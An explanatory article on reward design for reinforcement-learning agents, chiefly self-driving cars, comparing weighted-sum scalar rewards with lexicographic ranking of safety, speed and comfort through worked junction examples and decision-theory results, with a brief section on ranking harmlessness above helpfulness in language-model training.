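# Ranking safety above speed and comfort when an agent learns from a single reward

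## How one number comes to stand for safety, speed and comfort

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Such agents have beaten human champions at Go and at drone racing, and a growing body of research applies the method to self-driving cars. A good driver avoids crashes, arrives in reasonable time and gives passengers a smooth ride, and most people would rank those aims in that order. But the standard method accepts only one number per step, so someone has to decide how to combine the three aims into one number. That decision determines what the car does when the aims conflict.

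### From a moment on the road to an expected return

An agent acts in a series of time steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. For a car, the state might include its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe agents that choose whole manoeuvres, such as yielding or changing lane, and agents that set the steering angle and acceleration directly. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, so that in a given state the car yields nine times in ten and goes once. After the action, the traffic situation changes, and the agent receives a new state and a reward. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

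What counts is the total. A car that brakes for a red light gives up progress now and avoids something worse later, and a step-by-step tally would miss the point of braking. The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects over an episode, which here means one drive. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, which they apply once for every step of delay:

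return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a reason to hurry. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant dangers. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and is five seconds away, or 50 steps at ten steps a second. With γ at 0.99, the crash counts as 605 points. With γ at 0.95, which Murphy equates with a horizon of about two seconds, it counts as 77, less than a tenth of the penalty the designer set.

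Traffic is uncertain, so the same policy produces different returns on different days. The usual approach is to average the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities, to get the expected return. Under a given policy, the value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, and the value of an action is the expected return after taking it in that state. An agent with accurate action values can then choose the action with the highest value.

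Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, builds up these values from experience. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it has just taken slightly towards a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Finding the best action is simple when each action's value is a single number, because the agent can pick the largest. If each value were a list of scores for safety, speed and comfort, someone would first have to give the agent a rule for comparing lists.

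### Adding the objectives up

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes driving as a multiattribute problem. The attributes include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. A designer has to assign a number to each attribute and combine these into a single real number.

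Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest and most common safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. This treats a low-speed bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed. Others also penalise a short time to collision, the seconds left before two road users would collide if neither changed course. For progress, designers reward distance or speed, or apply a small penalty at every time step. For comfort, they usually penalise hard acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, though several of the reward functions in the review leave comfort out.

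To combine the figures, most designers use a weighted sum. They multiply each objective's score by a fixed weight and add the results:

reward = w(safety) × safety + w(speed) × speed + w(comfort) × comfort

The result is a scalar reward, a single number at each step. Li and colleagues report that most reinforcement-learning studies of driving use one. Many of the reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add the terms without weights. This is equivalent to giving every term a weight of 1, so each term's priority depends on whatever scale it happens to have.

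Recent papers still combine safety, speed and comfort in a weighted sum. The agent in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) learns from a sum with a term for progress towards the goal, a safety penalty that grows quadratically as other vehicles come too close, small penalties for jerk and sideways acceleration, and further terms for path-keeping and red lights. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training draws several of the weights at random from set ranges. The fixed part of the collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3, and the penalty for exceeding a comfort limit ranges from 0 to 0.0333 per step. When both are at their maximum, about ninety steps of harsh braking add up to the same penalty as the fixed part for one collision.

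A reward can also multiply its terms instead of adding them, and the agent still compares single numbers. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 32 steps and multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed and other qualities. The factors never fall below 0.1, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it into a loss. A collision anywhere in the stretch replaces its whole return with −5.

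Combining safety, speed and comfort in a weighted sum is practical because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. As Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) point out in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, this turns a problem with several objectives into an ordinary problem with one, so the standard algorithms apply unchanged. The practice also has a theoretical basis in the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of one signal can capture any goal.

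In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one objective can make up for a shortfall in another, and the designer may not know at what point it will do so. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows this with an agent that learned to merge onto a motorway. Raising the weight on jerk from zero to 0.00075 cut average jerk by 73%, from 5.68 to 1.52 metres per second cubed, and the car still never crashed in testing. Above 0.00075, the collision rate climbed as the weight grew. The formula doesn't reveal this threshold, and the researchers found it by training agents at different weights and counting crashes. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for ranked objectives, criticises weighted sums more generally for requiring a good deal of domain knowledge and a lot of tuning.

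### A car at a junction

An invented example shows how a single score trades safety against speed and comfort. A car is waiting to cross a junction, and a gap in the traffic is probably large enough. If the car goes now, it has a 1% chance of crashing, which scores −1000. Otherwise it gets across but loses 5 seconds, which scores −5. If it waits, it never crashes but loses 15 seconds, which scores −15. Waiting can end in a gentle stop, which deducts nothing more, or a hard stop, which deducts 2 points for comfort. Each second lost deducts one point, all the weights are 1, and there is no discounting.

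The expected return of going is 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × (−5), which is −10 − 4.95, or −14.95. Broken down by objective, the averages are these:

| Action | Safety | Speed | Comfort | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | −10 | −4.95 | 0 | −14.95 |
| Wait, gentle stop | 0 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Wait, hard stop | 0 | −15 | −2 | −17 |

Going scores 0.05 points higher, which is the value the reward gives to a twentieth of a second. An agent that learns this reward perfectly will go every time and crash on one visit in a hundred. A better learning algorithm would not help because, as Knox and colleagues observe, even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

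The obvious repair is a larger crash penalty. Write C for the penalty and p for the probability of a crash. Going then averages −pC − 5(1 − p), and this falls below −15 when

C > 5 + 10/p

For the car to wait at a junction with a 1% risk, the penalty must exceed 1,005, barely more than the designer's original 1,000. At a risk of 0.1%, it must exceed 10,005. If the designer doubles the penalty to 2,000 to be safe, going at the original junction averages −24.95, and the car waits. At a junction with a 0.1% risk, going averages −6.995 against −15 for the gentle wait, so the car still goes. The new penalty changes the car's choice only at the first junction, and a real car meets junctions with many different levels of risk.

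The comfort penalty can also lead the car to risk a crash. With a crash penalty of 1,100 and a 1% risk, going averages −15.95, which is worse than the gentle wait but better than the hard one. If the road is wet and only a hard stop is available, the car goes, partly because the hard stop is penalized for discomfort. Both waits rank above going only if the crash penalty exceeds 1,205.

### Ranking instead of adding

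A lexicographic order needs no exchange rate between objectives. It ranks options by the first objective and uses the next only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025), which is about planning routes for groups of agents, gives the example of a robot that operates among people and whose designers put safety before energy use.

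Strict ranking compares the options at the junction on safety first, then speed, then comfort. Going averages −10 on safety and both waits score 0, so going comes last regardless of its ten-second advantage. The two waits also tie on speed, at −15 each, so comfort decides between them and the gentle wait ranks above the hard one. If the crash risk dropped to 0.1%, going would score −1 on safety, which is still below 0, so the ranking would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the crash penalty were 50, or if waiting took an hour. The standing objection to strict ranking is that people may not want a car that waits an hour to avoid a tiny risk.

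*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains when a weighted sum can produce the same ranking. If every objective is measured in whole numbers, a designer can weight the first so heavily that one unit of it outweighs the largest possible difference in all the objectives below it combined, then do the same for the second, and so on down. At the junction, if crash risks came only in whole percentage points, any penalty above 1,205 would reproduce the lexicographic ranking of the three options.

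Real risks vary continuously, so the trick fails. The term 10/p grows without limit as p shrinks, so however large the crash penalty is, the risk at some junction will be small enough that going scores higher. The paper proves more generally that no formula that turns a list of continuous costs into one number, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can always put the first cost ahead of the second. Such a formula would need all its available values to distinguish levels of the first cost, leaving none to register the second.

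Researchers have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some keep the single reward and look for better weights. Others adopt the ranking itself, either as a strict order or as a preorder, which may leave some pairs of objectives unranked. A third group treats safety as a limit, using a constrained Markov decision process (MDP, the standard model of step-by-step decisions), in which the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others within set bounds. The fourth approach is to compare actions by their whole return distribution, the probabilities of all the returns an action may lead to, instead of by the average alone. Going now, for example, returns −5 ninety-nine times in a hundred and −1000 once, but never its average of −14.95. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a preorder. Researchers disagree about whether the average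 is a fair summary, whether any saving of time can justify a higher risk of a crash, and whether an agent can learn a ranked goal with the step-by-step methods that work so well for a single number.

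## The case for a single reward with the right weights

Someone who favours a single reward can agree that the car behaved badly at the junction and blame the designer's choice of weights. On this view, the car risked a crash to save ten seconds because the designer set the crash penalty too low, at 1,000 points. They would argue that any coherent set of priorities between safety, speed and comfort corresponds to some set of weights, and that the designer's job is to find those weights.

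The view rests on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that maximising the expected total of one signal can capture any goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and argues that intelligence, including perception, planning and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. The paper distinguishes this claim about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing any one goal from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express.

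Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to play safe when ahead, although no term in its reward mentioned safety. A car with the right reward might likewise learn to keep its distance without a separate penalty for tailgating. But winning at Go is a single objective, so AlphaZero never had to trade off several. On such trade-offs, Silver and colleagues say only that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. The argument that weights are all a designer needs comes from an older theory about gambles.

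### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles can be reduced to comparing averages. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to reinforcement learning. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Going now at the junction is one such gamble, with a 99% chance of a history that ends across the road and a 1% chance of one that ends in a crash.

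Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory asks four things of the designer's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one of them or finds them equally good. Declining to compare them isn't an option.
- Transitivity: if the gentle wait is at least as good as the hard one, and the hard one is at least as good as going, then the gentle wait is at least as good as going.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into both gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. A designer who prefers waiting to going should still prefer it when there is a 30% chance that the police will close the road whatever the car does.
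- Continuity: for any worst, middle and best outcome, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. If the outcomes are a crash, a 15-second wait and a clean crossing, there is some crash risk at which going and waiting are equally good.

If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign every history a number, called its utility, so that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Conversely, preferences that come from comparing average utilities satisfy the axioms. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

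The continuity axiom also gives the designer a way to find the numbers. At the junction, going and waiting are equally good when the crash penalty is 5 + 10/p, where p is the crash risk, so the designer can decide what risk is acceptable and calculate the penalty from it. Someone who thinks that saving ten seconds justifies at most a one-in-a-million chance of a crash should set the penalty at 10,000,005. The original penalty of 1,000 makes the car accept any risk up to about 1.005% to save ten seconds. Someone who chose 1,000 because it looked large probably wouldn't have agreed to that risk.

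People whose preferences satisfy the axioms have a break-even risk, however tiny, and therefore a finite crash penalty, even if they refuse to put a number on safety. Anyone with no break-even risk has to give up an axiom, and advocates of strict ranking give up continuity.

Completeness has critics too. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, and that a designer who uses a scalar reward rules out this possibility. They want researchers to be aware of this limitation, but don't ask them to abandon rewards.

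### From whole drives to single steps

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole drive, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward at every step. A simple fix is to make each step's reward the change it causes in the utility of the drive so far. However, that change may depend on everything that has happened since the car set off, and computing it may require a perfect memory. Bowling and colleagues therefore look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

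They find that a fifth axiom is needed, which they call temporal γ-indifference. When the same step is added to the start of two possible futures, the axiom requires the strength of the designer's preference between them to be multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide between a pleasant drive and a dreadful one, and one of the two has to begin with a red light. If γ is 1, the designer doesn't mind which drive gets the red light.

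Preferences that satisfy all five axioms have a utility of this form:

utility of a step followed by a history = reward for the step + γ × utility of the history

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the five axioms, and they checked the proof by computer, using Lean. They also gave an efficient algorithm for building the reward from the preferences. The result also holds when the goals belong to a designer rather than the agent, as they usually do with a car.

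A fairly ordinary preference about comfort violates the fifth axiom. Suppose passengers mind a second hard stop twice as much as the first, but mind lost seconds the same throughout. Adding a hard stop at the start of the drive then doubles how much they mind the next one without changing how much they mind lost seconds, so no single γ fits both. The designer can fix this by including earlier hard stops in the state, which lets the reward penalize the next one more. Many apparent counterexamples to the reward hypothesis can be fixed in a similar way, but this gives the agent a larger state to learn about.

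*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also considers an agent with several objectives, such as a taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A reward made of several numbers can express more goals than a scalar reward, but the additional goals violate at least one of the theorem's axioms. Constrained MDPs, for example, can violate both independence and continuity. The theorem therefore shifts the dispute from the choice of weights to whether a designer's priorities satisfy the axioms, which it does not establish.

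Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices violate the theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the designer still has to get the break-even risks from people, whose answers may contradict one another.

### A weight large enough to act as a ranking

A designer who rejects continuity and wants safety to come first, however much time it takes, may still be able to use a weighted sum. The whole-number trick, in which one unit of safety outweighs everything ranked below it, is a special case of a more general result.

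Write S for an option's safety score and L for its combined score on everything else, so that its total is wS + L, where w is the safety weight. Suppose that two options whose safety scores differ always differ by at least d, and that L varies by at most B across all the options. If option 1 is safer than option 2, then

total₁ − total₂ = w(S₁ − S₂) + (L₁ − L₂) ≥ wd − B

The right-hand side is positive whenever w is greater than B/d, so any such safety weight ranks the safer option first, however badly it does on the other objectives. If the options are equally safe, the first term is zero and L determines their ranking, as in a lexicographic order.

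If the safety score at the junction is minus the crash risk, the weight is the crash penalty. The risks are 0 and 1%, so d is 0.01. The combined score for speed and comfort ranges from −17 for the hard stop to −4.95 for going, so B is 12.05. B/d is then 1,205, the same threshold found by comparing the three options directly.

An agent chooses a whole policy, so the safety weight must give the right ranking of policies. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, some finite weight always gives the highest score to the policy that a strict ranking would put first. A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state, so with three actions and ten states there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such policies. Because their number is finite, there is a smallest nonzero gap between their safety scores, which serves as d. The spread of their scores on the lower objectives gives B. With any safety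 weight above B/d, the deterministic policy that comes first in the lexicographic order also has the highest weighted sum.

Policies that involve chance complicate this. A car that goes on one visit in a hundred and otherwise waits has a crash risk of 0.01%, and going less often can bring that risk arbitrarily close to zero. There is then no smallest gap in risk, so no finite weight can rank every such policy correctly. With a crash penalty of 2,000, going on one visit in a hundred and otherwise waiting gently averages about −15.10, which is better than the −17 for making a hard stop every time, even though the hard stop never leads to a crash.

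Allowing policies that involve chance does not change which policy ranks first, however. Abel and colleagues cite the standard result that every MDP has at least one optimal deterministic policy. Once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum defines an ordinary MDP, so no policy that involves chance can score higher than the best deterministic one. In the example, always waiting gently still has the highest score, at −15. The same holds at every weight above B/d, so no policy that involves chance can beat the winner in the lexicographic order either. If one were safer by any amount, a large enough weight would give it a higher score than the winner.

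Each further level of priority multiplies the weights. If comfort has a weight of 1, the weight on speed must exceed the range of comfort scores divided by the smallest difference in speed scores. The weight on safety must then be large enough for the smallest difference in safety to outweigh speed and comfort combined, at their new weights. At the junction, a weight of 1 on speed is enough, because the speed scores differ by 10.05 points and comfort can lower the total by at most 2. But if each objective's scores span one unit, and scores that differ do so by at least a thousandth, the speed weight must exceed 1,000 and the safety weight about a million. A fourth objective ranked above safety would need a weight of about a billion. Weights this large are possible in theory, but they can make learning harder.

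### The same argument for language models

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, use this reasoning to rank a language model's aims. They want replies to messages about self-harm to be harmless first and helpful second. A bare refusal may be harmless, but it can leave the user feeling dismissed. Their combined score is λ × harmlessness + helpfulness, where λ (lambda) is the weight on harmlessness.

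The proof assumes that both scores are bounded and that any two different harmlessness scores are at least some minimum gap apart. If no helpfulness score is larger than M in absolute value, then two of them differ by at most 2M, and the combined score reproduces the ranking when λ exceeds 2M divided by the minimum gap. In their system the model grades its own answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so M is 10, the gap is 1, and any λ above 20 works. Because scores from 1 to 10 differ by at most 9, any λ above 9 is in fact enough.

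Huang and colleagues then show that a model trained to fit this combined score gives the higher-scoring answer a higher probability, provided it did not strongly favour the other one beforehand. A model that draws its answers at random according to these probabilities will still sometimes produce the less safe one.

Their training method doesn't use λ. It collects pairs of answers in which one beats the other on harmlessness, or ties on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness, and trains the model to prefer the better answer. On SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, this raised the harmlessness of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

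For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on pairs ordered by a weighted sum of the two scores:

| Ordering of the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weights 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weights 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weights 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Strict ranking (SPA) | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA's advantage in helpfulness probably comes not from its strict ranking but from its other steps, in which the model rewrites its answers using their grades and the method drops prompts on which the grades look unreliable. The ranking itself changes little, because with whole-number scores from 1 to 10, weights of 9:1 order pairs almost exactly as a strict ranking does. The two differ only when one answer scores one point higher on harmlessness and the other scores nine points higher on helpfulness, which the weights treat as a tie.

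SPA's own ranking is also less strict in training than in its definition. The method gives more weight to pairs whose total scores are further apart, and the total counts harmlessness and helpfulness equally. If one answer is three points more harmless but three points less helpful than the other, their totals are equal and the pair has no influence on training, even though the ranking is meant to settle this kind of conflict.

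### Putting a price on a crash

A weight above B/d makes safety dominate, but it doesn't reflect how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money. A drive's score would be the total change in expected net profit for everyone it affects, including passengers, pedestrians and the companies involved. Outcomes with no market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Because every outcome would be in dollars, the designer could add the figures without choosing weights.

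The proposal addresses the difficulty of comparing outcomes measured in different units. Breaking a traffic law, for instance, can lead to a fine, hours with police and courts, and possibly jail time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to make such comparisons. They were surprised to find widely used prices for some outcomes that seem to have no price.

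The clearest case is death, where government agencies use the value of a statistical life to convert small changes in the risk of dying into money. If the value is $14.2 million, sparing one person a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives this value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.6 million for 2020, and it rises with prices and real incomes.

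Officials already add safety and delay together in this way. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical railway crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. With 1.52 people in each car and an hour of a person's time worth $21.80, the delay costs $403,155 a year. At the 2024 base-year value of $13.7 million per death, the deaths cost an average of $9.59 million a year. Safety makes up about 96% of the total, even though no rule puts it first.

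At the same prices, the original junction penalty looks far too low. One point stands for one second, and a second of one person's time is worth about 0.6 cents at $21.80 an hour, so a penalty of 1,000 points values a crash at about $6. A death, valued at $13.7 million, is equivalent to about 2.26 billion points. Even if only one crash in a thousand at this junction killed someone, deaths alone would justify a penalty of about 2.3 million points, before counting injuries and repairs. With that penalty, the car would go only when the risk of a crash was below roughly one in 226,000.

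Some outcomes are harder to price. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second. A price based on what passengers would pay for each outcome could capture this preference, though a car can't easily determine whether someone is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or a snack. Comfort is also hard to price, because late braking can frighten passengers even when it is safe. The designer also has to avoid counting the same harm twice, as when a collision penalty and a charge for vehicle repairs both include the damage to the car.

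Measuring outcomes in money gives the designer an exchange rate with a public justification, but it gives up the strict ranking, since the car will accept a small enough risk to save time. Knox and colleagues would consider this correct behaviour, because they think trading one genuine aim against another can make a drive better overall if the prices are right.

A designer who wants strict priority must set the penalty above B/d, and both B and d depend on the environment. At a junction with a crash risk of 0.1%, d falls to 0.001 and the threshold rises from 1,205 to 12,005. If heavy traffic lengthens the wait at the original junction from 15 seconds to an hour, B rises to about 3,597 and the threshold to about 360,000. For a fixed list of junctions, the designer can calculate the largest threshold and set the penalty above it. On public roads, the car will come to junctions that aren't on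 the list, where a penalty that put safety first at every junction in training may be too small.

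## The case for ranking the objectives instead of weighing them

A designer who ranks safety above speed and comfort doesn't have to guess how large the crash penalty must be at junctions the car has never seen. The agent keeps a separate score for each objective and compares the scores in order of priority. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued for separate scores in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept maximising reward and object only to the assumption that the reward is a single number. In their proposal, the agent receives one number per objective, and people choose the rule for combining or ranking the numbers.

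The two camps disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about the same argument, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after they gave a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew and colleagues argue that weights can't select every sensible compromise. Suppose the car at the junction can also edge forward for a better view before it crosses, and that this averages −5 on safety and −11 on speed. Edging forward is safer than going at once and quicker than waiting. Yet no pair of weights makes it the best option, because it outscores waiting only if the weight on safety is less than 0.8 times the weight on speed, and outscores going at once only if it is more than 1.21 times the weight on speed.

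This objection is much weaker if the car can vary its behaviour. If the car goes on half its visits and waits on the rest, it averages −5 on safety and −9.975 on speed, which is as safe as edging forward and quicker. The objection also doesn't help anyone who puts safety first, because they want the gentle wait, which a large enough safety weight selects.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping the scores separate. A self-driving car has to limit travel time, energy use and the harm it may do to passengers, other people, animals and property. The engineers who build it are probably not ethicists or lawyers, so the people who set its priorities need to see how each choice affects each objective. An agent with separate values could report that turning left takes a few seconds longer but halves the chance of hitting someone. If the priorities change, it can reuse what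 it has learned about each objective, whereas an agent trained only on the total has to learn again. Vamplew and his colleagues found that, on some problems, tuning a single-reward agent until it behaved safely took far longer than tuning a multi-objective one. They concede that multi-objective methods usually need more computing power and are much less developed.

A designer could get some of these benefits while still training on a weighted sum by having the agent learn the value of each term separately. A harder problem to avoid is that no formula for a single reward can reproduce a strict ranking when safety varies continuously.

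### Why no formula can reproduce the ranking

Each option has a safety score s and a speed score t, both between 0 and 1, with higher scores better, and the options fill a square. A short argument shows that no formula f can turn each pair of scores into one number so that the option with the higher number is always the one that ranks higher lexicographically.

- Take any safety score s. The fastest option at that level, (s, 1), ranks above the slowest, (s, 0), so f(s, 1) is greater than f(s, 0). The numbers between them form an interval on the number line.
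- Take a higher safety score, s′. Even the slowest option at s′ ranks above the fastest at s, so f(s′, 0) is greater than f(s, 1). The interval for s′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and the two never overlap.
- Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a ratio of whole numbers such as 3/7. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, every safety score gets a different rational number.
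- It is possible to write all the rational numbers in one endless list, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There are more safety scores than rational numbers to give them, so f is impossible.

If safety scores could only be rational numbers, a suitable formula would exist. A designer could list the possible scores, give the first an interval of length 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and stack the intervals in order of safety. The speed score would then determine the point within the interval. The formula still wouldn't be a weighted sum, because a second saved would count for a different amount at every level of safety.

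### Picking the winner and ranking the rest

A large finite weight may still work when there are finitely many states and actions, because it only has to rank the right policy first in one known problem, whereas the formula in the proof would have to order every pair of options correctly.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why a designer might need the reward to capture the whole order of policies. To make one particular policy optimal, when that policy takes a fixed action in each state, a designer can always use a reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. But a designer who already knew the right action in every state would not need learning. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed policies that training does find.

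Skalse and Abate prove that when a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives, a scalar Markov reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to comparing weighted sums of those returns. Few multi-objective tasks meet this condition. A lexicographic rule fails it whenever two of the objectives differ, meaning that each ranks some policies above others and the two rankings are neither identical nor exact opposites.

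At the junction, if the crash penalty is 2,000, a car can go without waiting on up to one visit in five, wait gently on the rest, and still score higher than a car that always stops hard and never crashes. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that limit to about one visit in 5,000.

Choosing a different scalar reward doesn't solve this problem. If the reward scores the gentle wait above the hard one by any margin, a small enough chance of going will lower the expected reward by less than that margin, so the agent will accept that chance to get the gentler wait. The only way to prevent this is to score the two waits equally, but then the reward no longer accounts for comfort.

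How much this matters depends on how well the agent is trained and how well the designer knows the environment. An agent that reliably finds the best policy for a fixed set of junctions loses nothing by using a large enough weight, but one that finds a less than optimal policy may end up with the risky policy when a safe but uncomfortable one was available. Skalse and Abate add that approximating a lexicographic order with weights requires knowing something in advance about the highest returns the agent can achieve. They leave open how badly an agent could perform in the worst case under such an approximation.

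### Expected utility without continuity

Strict priorities violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but that alone doesn't make them irrational, because much of expected utility theory holds without it. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences between gambles still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, they can be represented by giving each outcome a list of utilities instead of one. The designer averages each entry over the possible outcomes, as in ordinary expected utility, and compares the averages lexicographically.

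The theorem also works in the other direction, so comparing lists of averages in this way always satisfies the three remaining axioms. Anyone who accepts those axioms therefore has two options, a single scale or several scales in strict order.

The designer has more freedom in choosing these utilities than the single-number theory allows. Besides changing each scale's zero point and unit, the designer can add any multiple of the safety score to the speed score without changing how any two options compare, because speed matters only when options are equally safe. But Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many scales the designer needs or what they measure.

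Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) supply a condition that settles both. Their paper is *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, which is separate from the work on driving by Abouelazm and colleagues that shares its opening words. They add an axiom called Safety First, which singles out one outcome as infinitely bad. If p and q are any gambles over safe outcomes, and ε (epsilon) is any probability above zero, then

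a chance ε of the unsafe outcome, and otherwise p, is worse than q

If the unsafe outcome is a crash, p is a clean crossing and q is an hour's wait, then the axiom ranks the wait above a crossing with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash.

Continuity fails because no level of crash risk makes crossing exactly as good as a 15-second wait. Crossing is worse than waiting if there is any risk of a crash, and better if there is none. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for comparisons among safe outcomes, so the designer can still set an exchange rate between seconds and comfort.

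From these assumptions they derive a utility with exactly two parts. A crash scores (−1, 0), and a safe outcome scores 0 on the first part and its ordinary utility on the second. Averaging gives

utility of a gamble = (probability of safety − 1, probability of safety × expected utility if safe)

Going at the junction scores (−0.01, −4.95), the gentle wait scores (0, −15) and the hard wait scores (0, −17). The gentle wait comes first, the hard wait second and going last, as under strict ranking, and nobody has had to choose a crash penalty to get this order.

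For a drive made of many steps, they add an axiom called memorylessness: what has already happened doesn't change the designer's ranking of possible futures, unless it has ended the drive. The utility then builds up one step at a time. Putting a safe step in front of a possible future leaves the safety part unchanged and gives

new second part = probability of safety × reward for the step + γ × old second part

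Suppose the car loses three seconds at a red light and then goes at the junction, with γ equal to 1. The safety part stays at −0.01, and the second part becomes 0.99 × (−3) − 4.95 = −7.92, the same as a 99% chance of losing eight seconds. The three seconds count only if the car doesn't crash, because a drive that ends in a crash scores (−1, 0) whatever came before it. A distant crash also matters as much as an immediate one, which isn't true when a designer discounts a crash penalty along with everything else.

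Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that with ranked objectives, as in ordinary MDPs, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state is best from every starting point, provided there are finitely many states and actions. They prove this by keeping only the actions that are best for safety in each state. Every policy in the resulting smaller MDP is equally safe, so they can maximise the next objective in the usual way and repeat the process down the list. In constrained MDPs, by contrast, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

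The proof about policies doesn't quite cover the two-part utility, because it assumes that every objective is discounted and the utility's safety part is not. This doesn't matter for drives with a fixed maximum length, because a designer can include the time remaining in the state and work backward from the end.

A more serious limitation is that Safety First puts every unsafe outcome on the same level. If a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian both count as unsafe, the agent is indifferent between them. If the scrape counts as safe, the agent will accept one to save enough time. The general version of the theory allows more levels, but the designer has to decide where each kind of harm belongs. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases in which the aims can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler scalar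 reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

### Learning a value for each objective

Learning methods for ranked objectives are older than these theorems. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a donkey standing between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may empty the other, so it stays where it is and starves. They solve this by ranking staying alive above protecting the food.

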